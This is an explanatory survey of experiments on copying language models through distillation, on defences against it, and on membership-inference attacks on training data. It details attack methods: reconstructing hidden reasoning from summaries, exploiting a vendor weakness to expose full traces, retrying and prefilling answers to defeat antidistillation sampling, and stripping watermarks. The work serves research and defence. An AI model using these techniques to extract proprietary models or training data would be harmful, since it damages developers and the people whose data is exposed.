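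In 2023, several groups trained student models on ChatGPT's answers. One group claimed its model, Vicuna, had reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon lose their advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether models trained on another model's answers were as good as they seemed. They got most of their training data without querying ChatGPT, because users had already posted many of its answers online. They gathered about 50,000 conversations from a sharing website, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. They fine-tuned models with between 1.5 and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens.

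The students seemed successful at first. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated around 70 per cent of the best student's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's.

The students did much worse on tests with known answers, such as Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people can answer from Wikipedia. For comparison, the researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the same style and trained other students on them.

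| Student | Score before imitation | After training on broad conversations | After training on targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The broad conversations made both students worse at this test, while the targeted questions closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger student and ChatGPT.

The crowd workers had mostly been judging style. LLaMA wrote a list in 13 per cent of the cases where ChatGPT did before imitation training, and in 81 per cent after the most training. That is close to the 83 per cent agreement between two separate answers from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. In one example, both models answered a technical question about learning algorithms with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct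 and the student's was completely wrong. A reader who didn't know the subject would have had trouble telling them apart. Students also picked up ChatGPT's caution, producing less toxic text and declining some requests, so imitation can copy the effects of a developer's safety training as well as a model's style.

Gudibande and colleagues explained these results by arguing that a model gets most of its knowledge from its initial training, while fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. In this case, the initial training used roughly a thousand times as much text as the fine-tuning. Consistent with this, a larger base model improved the students much more than additional conversations did. They concluded that imitation could not close a large gap in ability, but that a company with an equally good base model could easily copy a rival's manner.

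Their conclusion applied to experiments that used simple ways of choosing prompts and trained only on finished answers, at a time when even the best open base models were weak. By 2025, people copying models had much stronger base models and teacher models that wrote out their reasoning.

### Learning from a teacher's working

A student model can learn far more from a reasoning trace than from a short answer. An answer such as "40" gives the student little to imitate and no clue about the method. A trace breaks the problem into steps, and each step may be small enough for the student to learn to produce from the ones before it.

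In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1. It had trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers and an algorithm makes the successful approaches more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists six student models that the company then trained with R1 as the teacher. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. These students did better than small models that the company tried to train directly by reinforcement learning, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

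DeepSeek was copying its own model, with unlimited access to the traces, whereas Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, had only API access to the model they copied. They sent about 59,000 difficult questions to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API returned its reasoning at the time. They dropped the questions that either of two Qwen models could answer, then chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on these took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost of the fine-tuning at a few tens of dollars, not counting the queries to Gemini or Qwen's own training.

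The researchers tested the resulting model, s1, on a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians (AIME), a broader set of competition problems (MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Reasoning examples used for fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the base of s1 | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
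| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, made to think longer | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the teacher of s1 | – | 60.0 | not tested | not tested |
| R1's student with 32 billion weights | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

To make s1 think longer, the researchers blocked its attempts to finish and added the word "Wait" to its reasoning. The model then continued, sometimes correcting a mistake.

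On AIME, s1 came close to its teacher, Gemini, but the exam has only 30 problems. Their scores correspond to 17 and 18 correct answers, respectively. Trouble with Google's API kept the researchers from testing Gemini on the other two sets, so they could compare the two models only on AIME.

The researchers' automatic grader marked the final answer correct in only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 examples. The student could apparently still learn useful methods, such as checking a step or trying another approach, from traces that ended in a wrong answer. The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 was not substantially better than training on the selected 1,000, while training on 1,000 random examples gave much worse results on AIME.

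The results of s1 and of Gudibande and colleagues are compatible. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, and s1's base model could already solve 84 per cent of MATH500. Fine-tuning seems to have made it apply its existing knowledge for longer and more carefully. In 2023, LLaMA lacked many facts that ChatGPT had learned, and training it to imitate ChatGPT's style could not supply them. How much a copier gains therefore depends on the student model's existing knowledge, and on whether the copier wants one of the original model's skills or all of them.

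### Full traces, summaries and bare answers

Developers have responded by making many commercial reasoning models return a summary of the reasoning trace with the answer, instead of the full trace. Suppose someone asks how many passengers remain on a train that starts with 120, after a third get off at the first stop and half of the rest get off at the second.

A bare answer is "40". A summary might read, "I work out how many passengers are left after each stop," which gives the method but leaves the student to fill in the steps. A full trace also includes the calculations: a third of 120 is 40, which leaves 80; half of 80 is 40, which leaves 40; and as a check, 40 + 40 + 40 is 120.

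Small models learn very little from answers alone. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares training on answers with training on full traces, using GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion weights, scored 57.7 per cent on GSM8K after training on traces and 5.2 per cent after training on answers alone. On MATH it scored 15.4 and 6.8 per cent. The gap on GSM8K was wider for a Qwen model half that size, which scored 74.9 and 6.1 per cent.

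In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model on the outputs of three commercial systems and averaged the results over three training runs.

| What the student learned from | GSM8K, % correct | MATH, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
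| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

On the school problems, training on the commercial outputs raised the student's score from almost zero to more than half. This probably overstates the improvement, because the untuned Llama was a base model that had not been trained to answer questions. Some of the gain may come from learning to set out a solution and state a result. A fairer baseline is a model trained on questions and answers alone, and the student trained on the commercial outputs still scored about 50 points higher.

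On MATH, most of the improvement came from the answers. The commercial outputs raised the student's score by between one and five points. The teachers were far more capable than the student, so the limit probably lay in the student or the training. In the same paper, Allouah and colleagues trained the student on traces from an open model with only seven billion weights, and the student scored about 57 per cent on GSM8K and 15 per cent on MATH. A modest free teacher was therefore about as useful to this student as the commercial ones. The experiment shows that commercial outputs contain usable training material, but the student was too small to measure how much.

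It is also unclear how much of the commercial models' reasoning the student received, because Allouah and colleagues call the outputs "summaries" in their introduction and "traces" where they report the results.

Someone copying a model who sees only summaries of its reasoning can try to reconstruct the full reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) used an open model whose reasoning traces anyone can read. They had a second model summarise these traces, then trained a third to reconstruct each full trace from the question, answer and summary. Finally, they gave the third model answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini and trained student models on the traces it wrote.

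Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.4 per cent on MATH500 after training on the reconstructed traces, compared with 16.4 per cent after training on GPT-5.4 mini's original answers and summaries. Some of this improvement may have come from R1, which supplied the traces used to train the reconstructing model. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ran another test that replaced R1 with a much weaker open model. A Qwen student scored 31.6 per cent on a set of university-entrance problems after training on the reconstructed traces, and 19.7 per cent after training on the weak model's own traces. The difference of about 12 points suggests that some of the improvement came from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs.

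The reconstructed reasoning doesn't have to match the original for a student model to learn from it. Zhang and colleagues used R1 as a target so that they could compare the reconstructions with the real traces. The reconstructions were over 80 per cent as long but shared only about half their words with the real traces. In some cases student models learned more from the reconstructions, perhaps because these left out the false starts.

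Even without summaries, a commercial model's "answer" often contains some working. In an example reproduced by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini answers a question about vectors by setting up the equations and solving them before giving the result. A student can learn more from such a reply than from the bare "40" in the train example, so experiments that compare traces with "answers" don't always measure the same difference.

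### Adding reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments stop after fine-tuning, but a company that wants a strong model would probably continue training. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) continued with reinforcement learning. They first had a small, untrained "expander" model turn summaries into approximate traces, then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on those traces. This student did worse than one trained on the full traces, but after both went through reinforcement learning, they performed essentially the same on the harder mathematics tests.

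The likely reason is that the two kinds of training have different effects. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a successful approach only if the student sometimes finds one, perhaps once in 50 attempts. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation increased the range of problems that students could solve when given many attempts, and that reinforcement learning then made them more reliable. Rough traces may be good enough to increase that range.

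They got similar results with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For comparison, they used a known weakness in the companies' systems to obtain the full traces, which customers don't normally see. They also trained a student on summaries from Gemini Flash 3.6, but had no full traces to compare with because Google had already fixed the weakness.

DeepSeek's small models learned more from distillation than from reinforcement learning, whereas Javaheri and colleagues found the reverse for almost every model they tried. Different teachers may explain this apparent conflict. DeepSeek's students learned from 800,000 examples with R1 as the teacher, while most of the students in the later experiment learned from a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. In the later experiment, distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either alone, which suggests that a serious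 copier would use both. The copier would then have to pay for the reinforcement learning, which usually takes the most computation of any part of training after the initial stage.

### From school mathematics to a whole model

Researchers use mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers with little computation, and they use small student models because universities have limited computing power. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the computing power to run reinforcement learning on models with more than three billion weights, and they avoided the companies' most capable models partly for safety reasons. They expect similar attacks to work on other tasks with checkable results, such as long programming jobs, but they tested only mathematics.

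A good result in mathematics may not carry over to other abilities. A student can improve at calculation by practising a method, but it can't work out an obscure fact that was missing from its training. Among the R1 models, the student with 32 billion weights came within 3 points of its teacher on MATH500 but trailed it by 9 on GPQA Diamond's science questions. The students trained by Gudibande and colleagues became worse at factual questions even as their answers looked more like ChatGPT's.

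Test scores also depend on the student's earlier training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the developers of their Qwen student had optimised it for MATH500. It scored 71.2 per cent before Zhang and colleagues trained it, and training on R1's answers lowered this to 61.0 per cent. The same answers could easily have raised the score of a student that started lower.

None of these experiments measures how well a student copies a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) as a whole. Researchers would have to compare the two on languages, factual knowledge, programming, long tasks that use tools, and responses to harmful requests. To measure fidelity as Jagielski and colleagues define it, they would also have to check whether the student makes the same mistakes. The experiments show that improving a particular skill can be cheap when somebody else has already trained the model, but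 they don't show what it would cost to reproduce everything else a frontier model can do.

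## Experiments with defences against copying

A developer that sells access to a model can act against copying in four ways. It can look for suspicious queries, alter the model's answers so that a student model learns less from them, add marks to the answers that a student model will pick up, or test whether a finished model is a copy. Marks and tests do not prevent copying, but they could help a developer prove that it happened.

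### Spotting suspicious queries

A single query from a copier usually looks like anyone else's, so detectors examine many queries together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, group incoming queries into windows of 1,500. A small language model converts each query into a list of numbers, and queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then compares the window with past queries from honest customers, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

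MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the honest sample − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If the window contains only honest queries, all three averages should be about the same. With averages of 0.5, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. A copier's queries might resemble one another more closely (0.7) than they resemble normal traffic (0.3), which gives 0.7 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The researchers compared honest samples with each other many times and set the alarm level at the value that 95 per cent of the comparisons stayed below, so they needed no examples of attacks.

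In tests on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, the detector flagged every window made up entirely of attack queries and 0.3 per cent of windows containing only normal queries. It caught 93.7 per cent of windows in which a tenth of the queries came from an attacker, and 59 per cent of those in which a twentieth did. Six older detectors, adapted to the same task, wrongly flagged between 7 and 17 per cent of windows containing only normal queries.

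When copying is rare, most alarms can be false even at a false-positive rate of 0.3 per cent. If one window in 1,000 comes from a copier, then out of 100,000 windows the detector would flag 100 from copiers and about 300 from honest customers.

The detector also needs a lot of traffic and a clean sample of past queries. It caught only about 1 per cent of 100-query windows in which 5 per cent of the queries were attacks. When the researchers added enough attack queries to make up 5 per cent of the "honest" sample, the false-alarm rate rose to 63 per cent. A copier who was already active when the developer collected its sample could therefore make the detector unreliable.

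Copiers can also choose queries that look more normal. In a test on classifying film reviews, this lowered detection from 84 to 70 per cent when attack queries made up a twentieth of the window, but also lowered the student's accuracy from 76 to 67 per cent. Many of the attack queries in the main tests came from a different kind of text than the normal ones, such as encyclopaedia articles when the normal queries were film reviews. A copier who sends ordinary-looking questions would be harder to spot, and Karchmer's theorem suggests that no efficient detector of this type can guarantee catching every copier.

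### Answers that teach less

Savani and colleagues introduced antidistillation sampling in 2025. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a change to how the teacher picks each token. The developer doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a small proxy student to work out what slight change to the proxy's weights would make it worse at a task such as mathematics. The system then makes the teacher more likely to choose tokens to which the proxy would assign a higher probability after that change, because training on those tokens should push a student in the same harmful direction.

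Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the system estimates their value to a student as 1, 0 and −1. It multiplies each probability by exp(−λ × value), where λ is the strength of the defence, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. With λ = 1, the probabilities become 18, 29 and 53 per cent. The word that was originally least likely is now the most likely, so a strong setting can make the answer worse for every reader.

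The damage is sometimes visible. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found correct final answers whose reasoning contained meaningless fragments or switched into another language. A test that checks only the teacher's final answers would miss this. Their own defence trains a small add-on to the teacher in advance, so the system doesn't have to run a proxy student while answering customers.

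Trace rewriting edits a teacher model's reasoning after it is generated, without changing the teacher model itself. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, a second language model follows an instruction to make each trace less useful for training while keeping the answer and the general sense. To find a good instruction, the researchers had another model propose several candidates. They trained proxy students on traces rewritten under each one, measured how much accuracy the students lost, and gave the scores back to the model so it could propose better instructions.

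The best instruction cut student accuracy by up to 61 per cent and left students below 20 per cent on both GSM8K and MATH. The teacher's scores rose by about 3 per cent on GSM8K and 22 per cent on MATH, because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. This gain depends on the experiment's unusual set-up, in which theteacher had 7 billion weights and the rewriter 120 billion, whereas a company protecting its best model has no stronger model to correct it.

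A developer could also give altered answers only to customers it suspects of copying. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, add a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations to change the style of its reasoning. The model might try a wrong approach and then abandon it, or digress into an unrelated problem. The style changes from one request to the next, which is meant to make it harder for a copier to recognise and remove. Student models trained on the altered answers were about 6 to 12 per cent less accurate on mathematics. The researchers assumed that the developer could already identify copiers reliably. The defence had little effect if it altered only half of a copier's answers.

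Some companies already alter what customers receive, for example by replacing full reasoning traces with summaries. Libon and colleagues also cite leaked source code for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which showed that the company was adding made-up tool descriptions to the instructions in some customers' sessions.

### Nine defences on three kinds of task

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared simpler ways of altering answers. A Qwen teacher with 14 billion weights answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general requests. Jiang altered the answers in nine ways and trained a separate student with 7 billion weights on each altered set. Three of the alterations paraphrased the answers to different degrees, three replaced 5, 15 or 30 per cent of them with plausible wrong ones, two cut them off at 512 or 1,024 tokens, and one removed the reasoning.

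Jiang tested the students in mathematics (MATH-500), programming (HumanEval+) and conversation (MT-Bench). For each test, Jiang divided the student's score by that of a student trained on unaltered answers, so a ratio of 1 means the defence had no effect. Removing the reasoning lowered the mathematics score from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.463. The other 26 ratios were between 0.93 and 1.03. The student trained on the most heavily paraphrased answers scored slightly higher in mathematics than the one trained on the originals. Removing the reasoning didn't hurt programming, perhaps because a working program already contains the steps of its solution.

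A ratio near 1 doesn't necessarily mean that a defence failed to stop copying. Jiang deliberately chose a student that was already capable, so the teacher's answers may have added little for a defence to block. The teacher and student also came from the same model family, which may make copying easier, and the copier didn't try to clean the data.

The defences also made the teacher's answers worse for honest users. Replacing 30 per cent of the answers reduced the teacher's mathematics score by nearly a quarter, and paraphrasing reduced its programming score by 9 to 12 per cent because it introduced errors into the code. Removing the reasoning cut the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent. This last result is odd because the teacher in Jiang's set-up writes a full response before the defence strips out the reasoning, so the final answer should survive. The stripping may often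 have removed or damaged the answer, in which case part of the student's decline came from bad answers rather than missing reasoning. A company that hides its model's reasoning but returns the answer intact would avoid this loss, but its customers would be less able to check the answer.

### A student that chooses what to learn from

Jiang's copier trained on everything equally. Allouah and colleagues studied one who gives more weight to the most useful answers. They describe the contest as a minimax game, in which the developer picks the defence that leaves the copier's best response as weak as possible:

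V(ε, ρ) = min over R in Π(ε, T) of [ max over S in Π(ρ, R) of E[v(x, y)] ]

*T* is the original teacher and *R* is the version the developer releases. The set Π(ε, T) contains all versions within a distance ε of *T*, which limits how far the developer can degrade its product. *S* is the mix of answers the student effectively trains on. The copier can emphasise some answers over others, but *S* must stay within a distance ρ of *R*. The value *v(x, y)* is how much the student gains from answer *y* to prompt *x*, and E is the average over prompts and answers.

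Once both sides know *v*, each has a simple best response to the other. The copier multiplies the weight of each answer by exp(η × v), where a larger η makes it more selective. As in the softmax formula, with η = 1, answers worth 2, 1 and 0 get 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the training weight instead of a third each. The developer instead multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(−λ × v). Antidistillation sampling approximates this rule.

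The student estimates an answer's value by checking whether training on it would reduce errors on a separate set of problems. One low-value trace in the experiment began sensibly and then repeated the word "raiding" over and over.

Allouah and colleagues also designed a defence called Product-of-Experts that takes less compute. It blends the teacher's token probabilities with those of a small proxy student. This suppresses answers to which the teacher gives a much higher probability than the proxy does. They then trained students with and without reweighting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

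| Test and defence | Teacher | Student that trains on everything equally | Student that reweights | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no defence | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH, no defence | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
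| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

Against antidistillation sampling, reweighting improved the student's accuracy by about 50 per cent in relative terms on both GSM8K and MATH. Against Product-of-Experts, the gain was 26 per cent on GSM8K and 44 per cent on MATH. Reweighting made almost no difference when there was no defence, so it seems to help mainly by ignoring the answers the defence has spoiled. Filtering out bad traces also helped, but less.

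These students sent no extra queries and did no rewriting, so a more determined copier should do at least as well. Both defences still left the student a few points worse off, so neither became useless. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the scores of both the teacher and the reweighting student by 5 points.

### How the verdict depends on the copier

Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against copiers with different resources. They describe a copier by the number of queries it can send, the number of different prompts it has, and what the API lets it do. Earlier tests usually assumed that the copier sends each prompt once and trains on the response.

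Libon and colleagues used the same models and 5,231 GSM8K problems as the original study of the defence, and considered only settings at which the teacher still got at least 70 per cent right. At the stronger of these settings, students in the original study did worse after training on the traces than before, so the traces appeared useless. But when Libon and colleagues deleted repeated passages from the traces, which any copier could do without making more queries, training on them helped students at every setting.

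Next, they let the copier send more queries and retry problems that the teacher had got wrong. At the three mildest settings, sending twice as many queries as there were problems brought the student almost back to the level it would have reached without the defence. At stronger settings, they gave the copier as many queries as an honest user would need, on average, to get a correct answer from the degraded teacher, and the student again recovered almost completely. The worse a defence makes the answers, the more often honest users must retry, and the harder it is for the developer to treat retries as suspicious.

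The final experiment used a feature of some APIs that lets customers supply the opening words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. Starting every answer with the word "First" raised the student's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, apparently because the defence adds less noise once the answer has a sensible beginning. With enough queries, the student recovered almost completely at every setting. DeepSeek's API offers this feature, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

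The same defence could appear to reduce student accuracy by 40 per cent or by only a few per cent, depending on these assumptions. A copier can retry wrong answers only if they know which ones are wrong. That is easy for school problems with published solutions, but not for open-ended writing, which has no answer key.

### Marking answers and testing suspects

A developer that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. One kind of watermark uses a secret key to choose a set of favoured tokens at each step and makes the model slightly more likely to use them. A student model trained on enough marked text may inherit the preference. If the key favours a quarter of all tokens, an unmarked text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 250 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of about 14. If a suspect model's text of that length contains 300, the count is more than three and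 a half standard deviations above the average. A count of 300 or more should happen by chance only once in several thousand texts.

The trace-rewriting researchers instead insert a statement of the form "trigger = target" into a tenth of the traces, where both words are arbitrary. The student learns the association, and the developer tests a suspect model by giving it the trigger and looking for the target in its replies. With 20 test queries, the researchers detected the mark in at least 99 per cent of trials on each of three students. The false alarm rate on models that had not trained on the traces was at most 2 per cent.

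Other marks did much worse in the same experiment. One that replaced words with synonyms led to false accusations in nearly every trial with 20 queries. Two that altered token probabilities cut the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 89 per cent to about 70, and one of them was no more detectable in students than in models not trained on marked text.

The planted fact also survived attempts to remove it. Paraphrasing the traces made the fact easier to detect, and deleting the words around every equals sign made the student worse at mathematics. However, the researchers assumed that the copier did not know the fact's wording, and a copier who did could search for it.

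A developer can also test a suspected copy without having marked anything beforehand. The DuFFin method gives the suspected copy and the original model the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often their answers agree. Shared mistakes can be evidence of copying, but two good models will also agree often because both answer many questions correctly.

### Six attacks against ten defences

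Researchers had mostly tested each defence with their own choice of models, prompts and copiers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark that holds these conditions fixed within each comparison. It covers six ways of copying a model and ten defences: three query detectors, three methods that alter answers, three marks, and DuFFin.

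Four of the attacks take prompts from a pool of 100,000, of which 80 per cent are real chatbot requests and the rest come from test collections. A fifth puts such prompts into templates, and the sixth starts with a few questions and generates follow-ups. Some attacks train the student to imitate the teacher's answers directly, while others train it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.

The researchers ran four of the attacks without defences, using budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. More queries hardly helped. Direct imitation averaged 60.7, 61.1 and 60.5 per cent over six tests, and two of the attacks got worse as the budget grew. With 10,000 queries, the students trained by direct imitation also repeated themselves more and wrote less like the teacher. These students were capable eight-billion-weight models before the training began, which probably accounts for much of their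 score. That makes it hard for any defence to lower the average much.

The researchers tested all the defences at 1,000 queries, with a Qwen teacher of 72 billion weights and a student of seven billion. The table shows student accuracy for three attacks. One defence, DOGe, retrains the teacher's final layer to mislead students.

| How the copier works | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
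|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates answers to prompts from the pool | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| Asks follow-up questions and imitates the answers | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

Trace rewriting lowered the score for all three attacks, but by less than one point. In its developers' own tests, the drop was up to 61 per cent. The two results are not directly comparable because the original experiment used mathematics problems with long traces, while most of the prompts here were ordinary chat requests, which may involve little reasoning for a rewriter to disrupt.

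The MMD detector caught all the traffic from the follow-up attack and none from direct imitation, which used prompts from the pool. It worked with batches of 50 queries, far fewer than the 1,500 in its developers' main tests. The benchmark is a weak test of false alarms, because it gave each detector only four honest batches, so a single mistake produces a rate of 25 per cent.

The marks were barely detectable in the students, even before anyone tried to remove them. One mark produced no signal in two of the three students. The test for the favoured-token mark appeared to show copying in the follow-up attack, with odds against chance of tens of millions to one. But it gave almost the same result for a student trained on unmarked answers, so a developer relying on it could have accused someone who had never seen a marked answer.

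DuFFin did worse than guessing at telling copied models from models that were not copies. Three copies agreed with the original on 25, 25 and 47 per cent of 508 questions, while four control models agreed on between 28 and 71 per cent. The copy had the higher score in only 17 per cent of the possible pairs of a copy and a control. The control with the highest score came from the same developer as the original, which may explain some of its agreement.

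Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether copiers could remove the marks by rewriting the marked answers before training new students on them by direct imitation. They either paraphrased the answers with a model or machine-translated them into French and back. The table gives the students' accuracy; a student trained on unmarked answers scored 58.3 per cent.

| Mark | Trained on marked answers | After paraphrasing | After translation and back |
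|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured tokens | 58.1 | 56.1 | 48.6 |
| Periodic signal in token probabilities (GINSEW) | 56.3 | 56.2 | 51.1 |
| Fingerprint designed to pass to students (ADFP) | 60.3 | 56.7 | 48.9 |

Paraphrasing and translation both weakened the favoured-token mark, but it was already too faint to prove anything. For GINSEW, paraphrasing raised the detector's score and translation lowered it. ADFP gave no signal before or after rewriting. Rewriting therefore had little to remove. It also lowered the students' quality, by 5 to 11 points with translation and by up to 4 with paraphrasing, and made their answers much less like the teacher's.

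A copier with better tools might avoid most of this loss. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that the same paraphrasing model couldn't undo their style changes, but a general-purpose model with 14 billion weights could. Some of the altered traces it rewrote became easier to learn from than they had been before.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders can argue that making copying slower and more expensive is enough, because a copier may then give up or finish too late to compete. Ngo and Chattopadhyay make this argument for secretly altering the answers sent to a suspected copier. A copier who loses an account knows to open another, but one who receives altered answers may keep paying for them and discover the problem only after training. They concede that anyone willing to pay for a capable rewriting model can largely undo the defence.

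The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much extra work each side must do. Allouah and colleagues measured antidistillation sampling at nearly the same strength as the mildest setting in Libon and colleagues' tests. At about that strength, the developer takes almost three times as long to generate each answer, while the copier can recover most of the loss by doubling its queries. If the developer protects every answer this way, it must do the extra computation for all its customers, but the copier only has to send more queries of its own. Doubling the queries would matter more to a copier who has few accounts and is trying to avoid detection.

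A defence that forces a copier to make up for poor traces with reinforcement learning, as Javaheri and colleagues did, makes copying more expensive, though a well-funded company may have planned to use reinforcement learning anyway. Libon and colleagues warn that a weak defence can be worse than none if a developer or regulator trusts it and stops looking for a better one.

Most of these defences also harm honest users. Hidden reasoning makes answers harder to check, altered answers may be wrong or unreadable, and a false alarm can leave a paying customer with deliberately worse service and no explanation. The shared random numbers that Diao and colleagues proposed avoid most of these problems. In the full version of their method, similar questions from different accounts receive linked random numbers, and student models trained on the answers did worse in mathematics and programming. The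 method would not stop a copier who needs only a thousand examples, the number that was enough for s1, and can collect them through a single account.

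## Experiments that recover training data

Membership inference is the mildest attack on training data, because the attacker already has a record and learns only whether the developer trained the model on it.

### Comparing models trained with and without a record

Text from a model's training data is usually a little more predictable to the model than similar text from elsewhere. Researchers measure predictability with the loss, the average of −ln(p) over a text's tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means more predictable text. A low loss alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data, because nearly any model can predict a nursery rhyme or a standard legal clause.

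The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and others introduced in 2022, corrects for this. The attacker trains a set of reference models similar to the target, some with the record in their training data and some without it. The attacker then measures the record's loss on every model, including the target, and checks which group's losses the target's loss resembles more.

| Model | Loss on the record | Average |
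|---|---|---|
| Four reference models trained with the record | 2.0, 2.0, 2.2, 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Four reference models trained without it | 2.3, 2.3, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Target | 2.15 | – |

Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the losses in each group follow a bell curve, the height of the curve at the target's loss is proportional to exp(−(loss − average)² / (2 × 0.1²)). This expression equals 0.88 for the first group and 0.044 for the second, so the target's loss is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data. An attacker who started with even odds would now be about 95 per cent sure.

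With language models, the two groups usually overlap much more. If the averages were 2.38 and 2.40, with the same spread, a target loss of 2.37 would give a ratio of only 1.04, from which the attacker would learn almost nothing.

Researchers often sum up an attack by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen member of the training data a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose two members score 5 and 2, and two non-members score 3 and 1. The member has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. An attack with a good AUC may still be too unreliable to support a definite accusation, so researchers also report how many members it catches when it wrongly flags only 1 per cent of non-members.

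### LiRA on language models

LiRA takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to train many models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on text from the web. Each reference model got a random half of a pool of texts, so every text was in the training data of about half the models. The researchers settled on 128 reference models per attack because doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2 per cent.

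Hayes and colleagues first attacked models that had gone through their data once, with about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The attack beat chance, but its AUC ranged only from 0.547, for a model with 489 million weights, to 0.699, for one with 85 million. For the largest model, it was 0.553. When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger models were consistently more vulnerable to the attack.

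Training on the same data more than once clearly raised the attack's AUC. The AUC was 0.620 against a model with 44 million weights that went through its whole dataset once, and 0.744 against the same design trained twice on half the data, for the same total number of tokens. For a larger model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. However, the second pass did not help the attack catch more members at very low false-alarm rates. A single pass could also push the AUC above 0.7. It reached 0.753 for a model with 140 million weights trained on about a million texts, fewer than the usual rule recommends.

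The attack's results for individual records were unstable. For many training records, it had close to a 50 per cent chance of correctly identifying them as members of the training set, and the answer could change with the random order of the training data. Few real attackers could afford this attack against a large commercial model, so the results are best read as a rough upper limit on what cheaper methods could achieve on models of this size.

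### High scores that came from dates

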